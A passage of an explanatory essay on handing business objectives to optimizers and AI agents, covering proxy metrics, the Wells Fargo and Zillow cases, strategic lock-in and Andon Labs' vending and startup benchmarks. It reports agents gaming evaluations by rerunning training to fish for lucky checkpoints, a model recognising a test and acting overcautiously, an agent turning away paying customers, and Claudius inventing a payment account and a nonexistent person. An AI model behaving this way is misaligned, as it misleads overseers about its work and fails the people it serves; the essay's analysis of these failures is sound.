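| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Objective at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first because the website began with too little revenue and engagement quality. It then falls below its starting point while the objective keeps rising. A trial that ended partway would have counted as a complete success.

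The floor at zero limits the damage here, but the theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that the true value and the objective are continuous and rise with every attribute they include. It also assumes that, for any level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that any change taken far enough becomes impossible or undesirable. For any level of true value, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing the objective eventually brings the true value down to that level or below, whichever attributes the objective includes.

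The proof starts from the state where the objective is highest among all feasible states worth at least the chosen level. From there, the machine can lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. The objective is now higher than in any state worth at least the chosen level, so a machine that maximizes it must end up in a state worth less than that.

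Firms rarely meet these conditions in full. Their losses are usually limited, since a customer can leave only once and a company can lose only what it has. Managers also tend to revise a target before a system has fully optimized it. The theorem does not address how long the good phase lasts, which is what a firm would most want to know.

### Wells Fargo's eight products

The American bank Wells Fargo measured how many products its customers had, such as checking accounts, credit cards and home equity loans. The usual reasoning is that customers who do all their banking in one place bring in more profit and are less likely to leave. A U.S. senator recalled at a hearing that the chief executive, John Stumpf, told shareholders in 2010 that the goal was eight products per customer because eight "rhymed with great".

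Here the optimizers were Wells Fargo's branch employees. They sold the average retail customer almost six products, according to Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services. Some also opened accounts that customers had not requested. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million, and the bank later raised its own estimate of potentially unauthorized accounts to about 3.5 million. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees and agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million in fines.

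The bank's independent directors had a law firm conduct 100 interviews and search more than 35 million documents. In Wells Fargo's *Board Report*, the directors blame a distorted sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive sales managers. So the target alone did not cause the scandal, because managers also put heavy pressure on employees who could reach it by cheating.

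There had been plenty of warnings. An internal investigation in 2004 found an increase in sales manipulation. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also received complaints, and its examiners wrote in 2010 that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal. The regulator's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* later concluded that the examiners had not taken appropriate action.

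Senior executives had weaker incentives than branch employees to raise the number of products per household. *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) notes that this number counted toward branch employees' pay but was not a specific measure in executives' bonuses. The executives' contracts also let the board take back pay. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the board had recovered a further $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business. These safeguards did not change the incentives of the branch employees who opened the accounts.

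### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. One widely used algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for the patient's need for care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital.

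At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Because the algorithm scored patients on predicted costs, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity in illness would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

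The remedy was to change what the system predicted. Nobody had gamed the measure, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have solved the problem. The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The test used past data and does not show how many hospitals changed their systems. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires federally funded health-care organizations to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

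### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its news feed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Engineers turned this aim into a points system. Internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 showed that a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as an angry face 5, and a significant comment 30.

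Facebook wanted friendly conversation, but people also comment on posts that outrage them. Its own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the new ranking had led them to publish more negative posts. One party in Poland estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80%. This was an adversarial failure, because the parties changed what they published to suit the measure.

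The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's employees and the parties believed, but weaker evidence of the effect on the public. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

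Facebook revised the system repeatedly. In 2020 it stopped using some predictions about reshares to rank political and health posts, and that September it reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. It started showing less political content in 2021, then reversed that policy in January 2025.

### One objective or several

An obvious response to such cases is to put more of what the firm wants into the objective. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that a firm should have a single objective, because it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension. If managers have to serve shareholders, employees and customers without a rule for trading off their interests, they can justify almost any decision. Jensen chose the firm's total market value as the objective. His argument relies on the economic result that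 society does best when every firm maximizes its market value, provided there are no monopolies or externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders).

The logical point does not settle which objective to choose, because a weighted sum of several goals is also a single number that software can maximize. The economic point is weak for some decisions that firms now automate, such as pricing, where software can raise a firm's market value by exploiting monopoly power. Market value is also impractical as a direct target for everyday decisions. Nobody can observe how one refund affects it, so the firm would again need a proxy.

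Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, propose a formula that states the trade-offs explicitly:

U = (θ₁S^ρ + θ₂E^ρ + θ₃C^ρ + θ₄P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S, E, C and P are the welfare of shareholders, employees, consumers and the wider public. The θs are the groups' weights, and ρ controls how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. Take two groups with equal weights. If ρ is 1, a plan that gives one group 100 and the other nothing scores 50, the same as a plan that gives each group 50. If ρ is 0.5, the first plan scores only 25, while the second still scores 50.

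Foster and Rawski tested whether a language model could follow such a formula. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 1,000 invented business decisions about wages, prices or spending on public benefits. Each decision came with two to five options and the exact effect of each on the four groups. They estimated the weights that best explained the model's choices. They then trained three versions of the model, each with a different set of target weights, on 10,000 further decisions and tested them on the original 1,000.

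| Model | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no context | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Profit-maximizing: target | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Profit-maximizing: result | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Balanced: target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Balanced: result | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Nonprofit: target | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Nonprofit: result | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

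The untrained model already had preferences, which did not match those of any particular firm. Telling it that it worked for a profit-maximizing company raised the weight it gave shareholders to 0.57. Training moved the model closer to the target but not all the way, and the profit-maximizing version still gave employees more than a quarter of the weight. Foster and Rawski call the support for an exact match "mixed", and newer models might do better.

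Explicit weights are useful because people can argue about them. If employees object to a schedule, managers can trace it back to the weights and change them. But the experiment avoided the main problem with proxies by giving the model the exact effect of each option on each group. A real firm doesn't know how a price change will affect the welfare of its employees or the public. It would need a proxy for each group's welfare, and an optimizer could exploit the weakest one. A firm's leaders may also be unable to agree on the weights, as Foster and Rawski acknowledge.

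### Limits, revisions and implied terms

A firm can also forbid certain actions, no matter how much they would add to the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such constraints as substitutes for incentives. In their model, an employer should restrict outside activities most strictly when the employee's main work is hard to measure. In the customer support example, suppose the firm limits gaming to 2 units of effort. The software then puts 8 units into service, which gives a metric of 24 and a true value of 22. It still uses the full 2 units of gaming, because an optimizer usually goes right up to a limit that lowers its score. The firm can enforce the limit only if it can recognize gaming, so constraints work best for things a firm can check exactly, such as a maximum price or a spending limit.

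Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a broader constraint that requires the machine not to change any attribute omitted from its objective. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the constraint is hard to implement because the machine would have to protect things that nobody has listed.

They also show that regular revision can work. At each review, the person chooses the attributes where a small improvement is worth the most for the resources it uses. The website should begin with revenue and engagement quality, because it has so little of them. When all four values reach 5, no pair deserves priority, and the designers should stop the machine. Revision is guaranteed to work only if the machine wastes no resources, does not interfere with the revisions, and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The last condition is a problem for firms that automate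 in order to act faster. Facebook took more than two and a half years after introducing its new ranking to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask why incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way. A worker with the same contract would walk around it, even though the contract does not mention the vase. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed, and so treats care for the vase as an implied term. Law and custom supply many such terms, and courts can settle disputes about them.

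Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult these outside norms. They do not think designers can write the norms down in advance, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, and a strict rule against breaking things would do harm.

Language models have made part of this easier since 2018. A model trained on human writing can usually predict that the owner would not want the vase broken, but it may not act on that prediction, especially if its only instruction is to maximize a bank balance. The model has no wages to lose, so the firm and sometimes its directors pay for the broken vase.

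## Learning only from one's own choices

A firm can give its software the right objective and still get a poor strategy. The software corrects its forecasts using the results of its own choices, so those choices also determine what it learns. Selling airline seats is a simple example.

### How a forecast can spiral down

In 1972 Ken Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, proposed a rule for how many seats to hold back for passengers who book late and pay full fare. The airline should protect one more seat as long as

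full fare × P(full-fare demand ≥ y) > discount fare

Here y is the number of protected seats, including the one in question, and P is a probability. With fares of $600 and $200, the airline should protect a 50th seat if the chance that at least 50 people want full-fare tickets is more than one in three. If that chance is 40%, protecting the seat brings in $240 on average, more than the $200 from selling it today. An airline that knew exactly how many people would want full-fare tickets would protect that many seats.

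Littlewood's rule treats full-fare and discount passengers as separate groups. But a business traveler who would pay $600 will usually take a $200 ticket if one is on sale. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyze what happens when an airline ignores this and forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales. Cheap tickets reduce full-fare sales, which lowers the next forecast, so the airline reserves fewer seats for full-fare passengers and sells even more cheap tickets.

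Suppose a plane has 200 seats. One group of 120 travelers would pay $600 if they had to, and another group of 120 would pay at most $200. Both groups ask for discount tickets, and each gets half of them. The software starts with the correct forecast of 120 full-fare customers, then uses each flight's full-fare sales as its forecast for the next.

| Flight | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
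|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 80 | $64,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 60 | $60,000 |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 50 | $58,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | 45 | $57,000 |
| Eventually | 40 | 160 | 40 | $56,000 |

By the end, the software protects 40 seats and sells 40 full-fare tickets, so an audit of its forecast would find no error. Yet 120 people would still pay full fare if a flight had no discount tickets, and that flight would bring in $72,000. The software does not try this because it forecasts that such a flight would sell only 40 tickets and bring in $24,000.

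More data of the same kind would not help. The airline needs to record whether discount tickets were available when each full-fare ticket sold, and to vary the number of discount tickets enough to see the effect. The example assumes that many business travelers switch to discount tickets. If only a few did, the forecast would settle much closer to 120.

### Zillow's home-buying business

The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business used software to estimate what a house would sell for, made the owner a cash offer, did some repairs and put the house back on the market. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

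Zillow took a $304 million write-down in the third quarter of 2021 because it had bought houses for more than it then expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 houses that quarter and sold 3,032, so it committed most of the money before it could learn from resales whether its prices were right. Its home-buying segment lost $881 million before tax for the year.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, telling shareholders that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". House prices had risen unusually fast earlier that year and then slowed, which would mislead any forecast fitted to the rise. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had also raised offers above the software's figures to buy more houses. When Zillow paused its purchases in October, it cited a shortage of workers to renovate the houses it already had. Delays made forecasting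 harder because Zillow then had to predict each house's price further ahead.

Another explanation is that owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the software is right on average, but half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, then out of every 100 offers the firm buys 30 houses for too much and 10 for too little. It overpays by an average of $10,000 a house. Testing the software on all houses would not reveal this, because the errors would average out to zero.

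Zillow's figures do not show how much each of these causes contributed. Its larger rival Opendoor stayed in business, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened, so Barton's explanation has some support too.

Zillow's losses showed within months that its forecasts were wrong, and people then closed the business. The airline in the example never sees evidence of its mistake, because its poor strategy produces exactly the results it expects.

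### An industry in which AI chooses every strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* studies the same problem across whole industries. In its model, every firm adopts whatever business model its AI system picks from a catalog, and the system receives results only for business models its firm has used.

Each system gives every rule in its forecasting library a weight, the probability that the rule is true. After every result, the system does a Bayesian update, multiplying each weight by the probability that the rule had given to that result and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two rules start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of a good year at 80% and the other at 40%, their weights after a good year are two thirds and one third.

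The system then estimates the discounted cash flow from each option over a fixed number of periods, picks the best option, and repeats this in the next period. The limit on how far it looks ahead matters little if that limit is long. Suppose a firm can gain or lose at most $100 per period and a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. If the system looks 20 periods ahead, a different choice today could add at most $219 to the firm's present value, judged by the system's own forecasts. If it looks 50 periods ahead, the most it could add is about $9.

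The main theorem is that the market almost surely reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium after a finite time. Each system then makes the best choice according to its forecasts. These forecasts are nearly correct about what will happen to its firm, but can still be badly wrong about business models it has never tried.

The forecasts become accurate because the paper assumes that each library contains a rule that is exactly right about the results the firm will see, and that the system gives this rule some weight from the start. The rule has to account for the behavior of rivals, whose systems are also learning. The paper calls this assumption strong and deliberately favorable to AI. The market must also stay the same, meaning that a given combination of business models always has the same chances of producing each outcome. A new technology could change those chances.

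The paper adds that convergence can happen quickly, but the theorem guarantees only that it happens eventually. A firm that changes its business model may wait a year or more for a clear result, so collecting a hundred results could take decades, and the market would probably have changed by then.

#### An example with two firms

In the paper's example, two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and the lowest of these is half of what a monopolist would produce. If both produce 30, neither can gain by changing only its own output, which economists call a Cournot equilibrium. If both produce 45, the price equals the cost per unit. The firms observe the price, but 10% of the time they see a wrong one.

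Both systems initially associate low output with high prices. The table shows a system's estimate of what each option earns and what the option would actually earn on average, at the observed prices, if the other firm kept producing 22.5 units. The first column comes from the paper, and the other two follow from its numbers.

| Output | Expected profit at the start | Expected profit after long experience | Real average profit |
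|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 959 | 959 |
| 30 | 778 | 778 | 1,080 |
| 45 | 534 | 534 | 1,026 |

Both systems choose 22.5 units because that option has the highest estimated profit. The price is usually 55, so the estimate soon rises. Because neither system tries producing 30 units, neither learns that it could earn more that way, and customers keep paying more than the competitive price. Prices stay high without the threat of punishment that the two shops in the earlier example needed.

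This outcome depends on the starting beliefs, which were chosen to make the logic clear. If we ignore the errors in observed prices and suppose instead that both systems expect a price of 40 whatever they produce, both would begin with 45 units, find that the price was 10 and that they earned nothing, and switch to 30 units. The price would then be 40, as they expected, and they would stay at the Cournot equilibrium. So the theorem shows that delegated strategy settles down, but high profits are only one possible result.

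#### What lock-in means

In the paper, strategic lock-in means that firms almost stop trying new business models even though many remain in their catalogs. A locked-in firm may still look innovative: if its business model is to develop and launch new products, it could keep doing so for years after its system had stopped considering any other kind of business. To detect lock-in, a firm could record when it last tried a business model it had not used before, and separately check whether its forecasts for the models it already uses have stopped changing.

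Lock-in also depends on the choice rule. In the paper, a system tries an unfamiliar option only when it predicts the trial will be worthwhile. A system that sometimes picked options at random would eventually correct its mistaken beliefs, if the market stayed the same for long enough. Random trials are practical for prices, which are cheap to test and easy to reverse, but nobody could try a billion business models that way.

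People can get stuck for the same reason. The paper cites work by Repenning and Sterman (2002) on managers who learn only from the results of what they already do and therefore invest too little in improving their processes.

In a second version of the model, the market can produce outcomes that a system has no category for. The system adds the missing category, extends its forecasting library and starts learning again. The market still settles, because the number of possible surprises is limited and each extended library is assumed to contain a true rule. A third version lets a human manager discover a business model that was missing from the catalog. This discovery also restarts the learning, and the market settles into a new equilibrium that may be better or worse for the firm.

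### Why managers may leave a profitable market alone

A manager who suspects that a better business model exists still has to decide whether to look for it. The search costs money, and a successful one may upset a market that currently suits everyone in it. In the paper, the manager should search only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V

The left side is the expected gain. The search succeeds with probability η and, after the market takes d periods to settle, reduces the firm's costs by s per period. A dollar next period is worth δ today. The manager believes that with probability ω prices will stay high and the firm will keep its savings. Otherwise, rivals will catch up and compete the savings away. On the right side, K is the cost of the search, φ is the expected cost of retaliation and disruption, and V is the present value of carrying on as before.

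Suppose a search has a 50% chance of saving $20 million a year, in a market that would need two years to settle. If δ is 0.9, ω is 80%, and K and φ are $10 million each, the left side is $48.6 million. The right side is $39 million for a firm whose present strategy is worth $200 million, so that firm should search. If the strategy is worth $600 million, the right side rises to $77 million and the firm shouldn't search.

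Cheap capital encourages searching because the benefits arrive late. If investors demanded a 25% return (δ = 0.8), the left side would fall to $19.2 million, which is less than K and φ alone, so neither firm would search. The paper therefore predicts that new business models will come from patient firms, such as utilities and diversified conglomerates, and from new entrants, which have no existing profits to protect.

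The argument is plausible, but the formula supports it less well than it seems. V appears on the right side because the formula sets a firm's earnings to zero while the market settles after a successful search. If the firm kept its normal profits during those years, V would drop out, and a lucrative business would be no reason to hold back. The formula also makes the bad outcome too mild, since it subtracts only an amount equal to the value of the savings, while the paper describes a market in which profits approach zero. If the bad outcome wiped out profits, the firm with the most to lose would again have the strongest reason to hold back.

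### Whether AI can find the missing option

The paper assumes that people can sense when their understanding of a market is incomplete and look for what is missing, but that current AI systems cannot. It leaves open whether this difference will last.

The theorems hold without the assumption. A new business model would restart the learning whether a person or a program thought of it, and a program that maximized the same cash flow as a manager would have the same reasons to leave a lucrative market alone. But the assumption matters for the paper's practical advice, which is to let AI choose among the listed options and have managers regularly check whether the list is still adequate.

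To support the assumption, the paper lists five weaknesses of AI. Systems forget old skills when they learn new ones, need many examples, do badly on unfamiliar problems, reason poorly about cause and effect, and do not set their own goals. Much of the research the paper cites dates from 2017 to 2024, and some of it no longer describes the best models. For unfamiliar problems, the paper cites ARC, a set of visual puzzles François Chollet introduced in 2019, and a 2023 study in which AI did much worse than people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later, interactive version. The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. It adds that the test's organizers saw a real advance in interactive reasoning but no proof of general intelligence.

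Mathematics provides stronger evidence that AI can find things people have not listed for it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A catalog of the methods known to mathematicians would not have contained that code. Another of the results solved a problem that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

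But people had already stated these problems precisely, and a computer can check many such proofs. A system can easily discard thousands of bad ideas when it quickly learns they are wrong. A firm with a new business model has to wait for customers to respond, and even then it may not know whether the idea or the economy produced the result.

AI did worse at a research task in which experiments took a lot of computing time and gave noisy results. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and asked each to invent a new technique for training AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a technique that human researchers had published and that neither model had seen. The better model achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for slower training, apparently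 by copying earlier methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved versions of the model it was training. A firm that let such a system test new strategies might receive favorable reports about strategies that had no effect. Newer models whose training data probably included the published technique still failed to match it, so they had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

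The newest models had not fully overcome this by November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six of them, including the two in the title, tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed by Fable 5.2's creativity and judged a video it made from a single request to be about as good as a human expert's work, but he also found important areas where the model fell well behind people. Making an inventive video on request is also easier than noticing that a firm is in the wrong business.

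Research on business strategy itself is still early. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that language models could write and evaluate business plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This is good evidence that AI can produce respectable strategies, but weaker evidence about unusual ones, because the study used investors' opinions as its benchmark rather than success in the market.

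*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* appeared in a special issue of *Strategy Science*. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the issue's editors, Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and colleagues (2026), argue that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Their argument fits the contrast between mathematics and Epoch's research tasks. It also suggests that firms will delegate pricing long before decisions to enter new industries.

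Simulating strategy is one way to make it easier to measure. A paper by Allen and McDonald in INFORMS's *Special Issue on Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) uses strategy simulations to benchmark AI. A system can play a simulated market a thousand times and try a different strategy each time, which no firm can do in a real market. However, the designers of a simulation have already decided which strategies are possible and how customers will respond, so a system that masters it may still miss an option that the designers did not think of.

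## AI agents that run whole businesses

A vending machine business is small enough for one AI agent to run entirely, and it has become the usual test of whether agents can manage a firm. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has had agents run such businesses in simulations and in real offices. It has since let them run a shop and start their own companies. The results give evidence of both how well agents run a business and how they treat suppliers, rivals and customers.

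### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, and honest ones may deliver late or go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, too many to fit in a model's context window, so the agent has to keep good notes.

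Under its instructions, the agent must maximize profits and will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. That measure leaves out unsold stock, suppliers' trust and customers' goodwill. A real owner would want the business to have that trust and goodwill in its second year, so the balance is a proxy for what an owner wants.

Scores have risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with $15,515. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. That lead is smaller than the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Astra's score, so the two models may be equally good.

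Both are far below the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI. The best score has been rising by about $820 a month and, at that pace, would take nearly five more years to reach that level. The $63,000 is an estimate, not the result of a person playing the game.

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at low prices by bargaining or looking for better suppliers. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning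 filled up the model's working memory, so it had to condense its history more often and forgot more.

新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and came 12th with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of this result. The suspicion was also partly justified, since the simulation includes suppliers who cheat.

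The scores don't include the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Sol earned $14,428 and Astra about $1,090 more, but subtracting the fees reduces Astra's lead to about $380.

Running a vending machine also involves few strategic decisions, since the agent cannot choose its industry, its location or the size of the machine. Another simulation, CEO-Bench, gives the agent more to decide. The agent runs a startup for 500 days through a Python programming interface. It has to infer how the company is doing from indirect evidence, the feedback is late and noisy, and conditions keep changing.

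### Project Vend and Andon Market

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. It consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

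Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

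On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

Most of the other mistakes have a simpler explanation. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Its instructions told it to generate profits, so the objective was roughly right, but its trained habits were stronger. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents also often put pleasing customers ahead of earning money, and that none had made a meaningful profit, although people at the company regularly intervened.

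In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better records of what its goods had cost, and a second agent that acted as chief executive. Claudius also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became less common, although the new chief executive approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. Customers could still exploit such agents. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* "systematically manipulated the bot" running another machine until it had given away its entire stock and gone bankrupt.

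In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending machine at Anthropic ran so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that humans probably could not do much better. His company sells this kind of technology, so an independent audit would be more convincing. But the claim is plausible for an office vending machine, whose captive customers say what they want.

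Andon Market, the company's AI-run shop in San Francisco, has to attract people from the street. According to Slashdot's summary, a reporter for the local news site SFGATE visited in September 2026 and found no customers, nothing useful for sale and fast-growing losses. One visit is weak evidence, but if the reporter was right about the goods, the shop's weakness was strategic. Choosing products for strangers is harder than restocking a fridge for colleagues, and the shop gets no feedback from people who never come in.

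### Fifteen real companies in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, lets agents choose what business to start. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece. Their ideas included same-day funeral programs and energy reports for building permits.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15 companies run by AI agents all lost money. The companies launched on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours. Each had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and web hosting. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

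| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per company | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 | −$64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 | −$134 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 | −$273 |

Andon Labs ranked the three models by average profit. All three lost money, so an agent that never opened for business would have ranked first with a profit of zero. Astra won with the smallest average loss, although it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per company on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally.

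Andon Labs attributed Astra's inactivity more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The pessimism was right, at least over three days, since Fable spent about $1,700 to earn its $698. But Astra had little way of knowing this because it barely tried to sell, much like the airline that never tested a flight without discount tickets.

Fable may also have been closer to a working business than its rank suggests. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640, close to what it spent, though filling the extra orders would have added costs. Each model had only five companies, so a single bad idea can decide the ranking. The funeral printer accounted for half of Fable's losses, and without it Fable's average loss would have been $128.

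Ranking agents by profit over such a short period therefore rewards caution more than skill. A better measure of management would cover months, so that advertising had time to earn back its cost and customers could return, and it would show revenue and spending as well as profit. It should also include the cost of running the models, which the published losses leave out.

The model fees for an AI agent can be much larger than the spending and earnings of the business it runs. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on model fees, and earned nothing. Almost all of them spent most of their time idle because they had told their own programs to wait. One was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

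### How agents treat suppliers, rivals and customers

Most of the evidence about how these agents behave comes from the vending simulation and its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so price wars are common and agents have a lot to gain from agreeing to avoid them.

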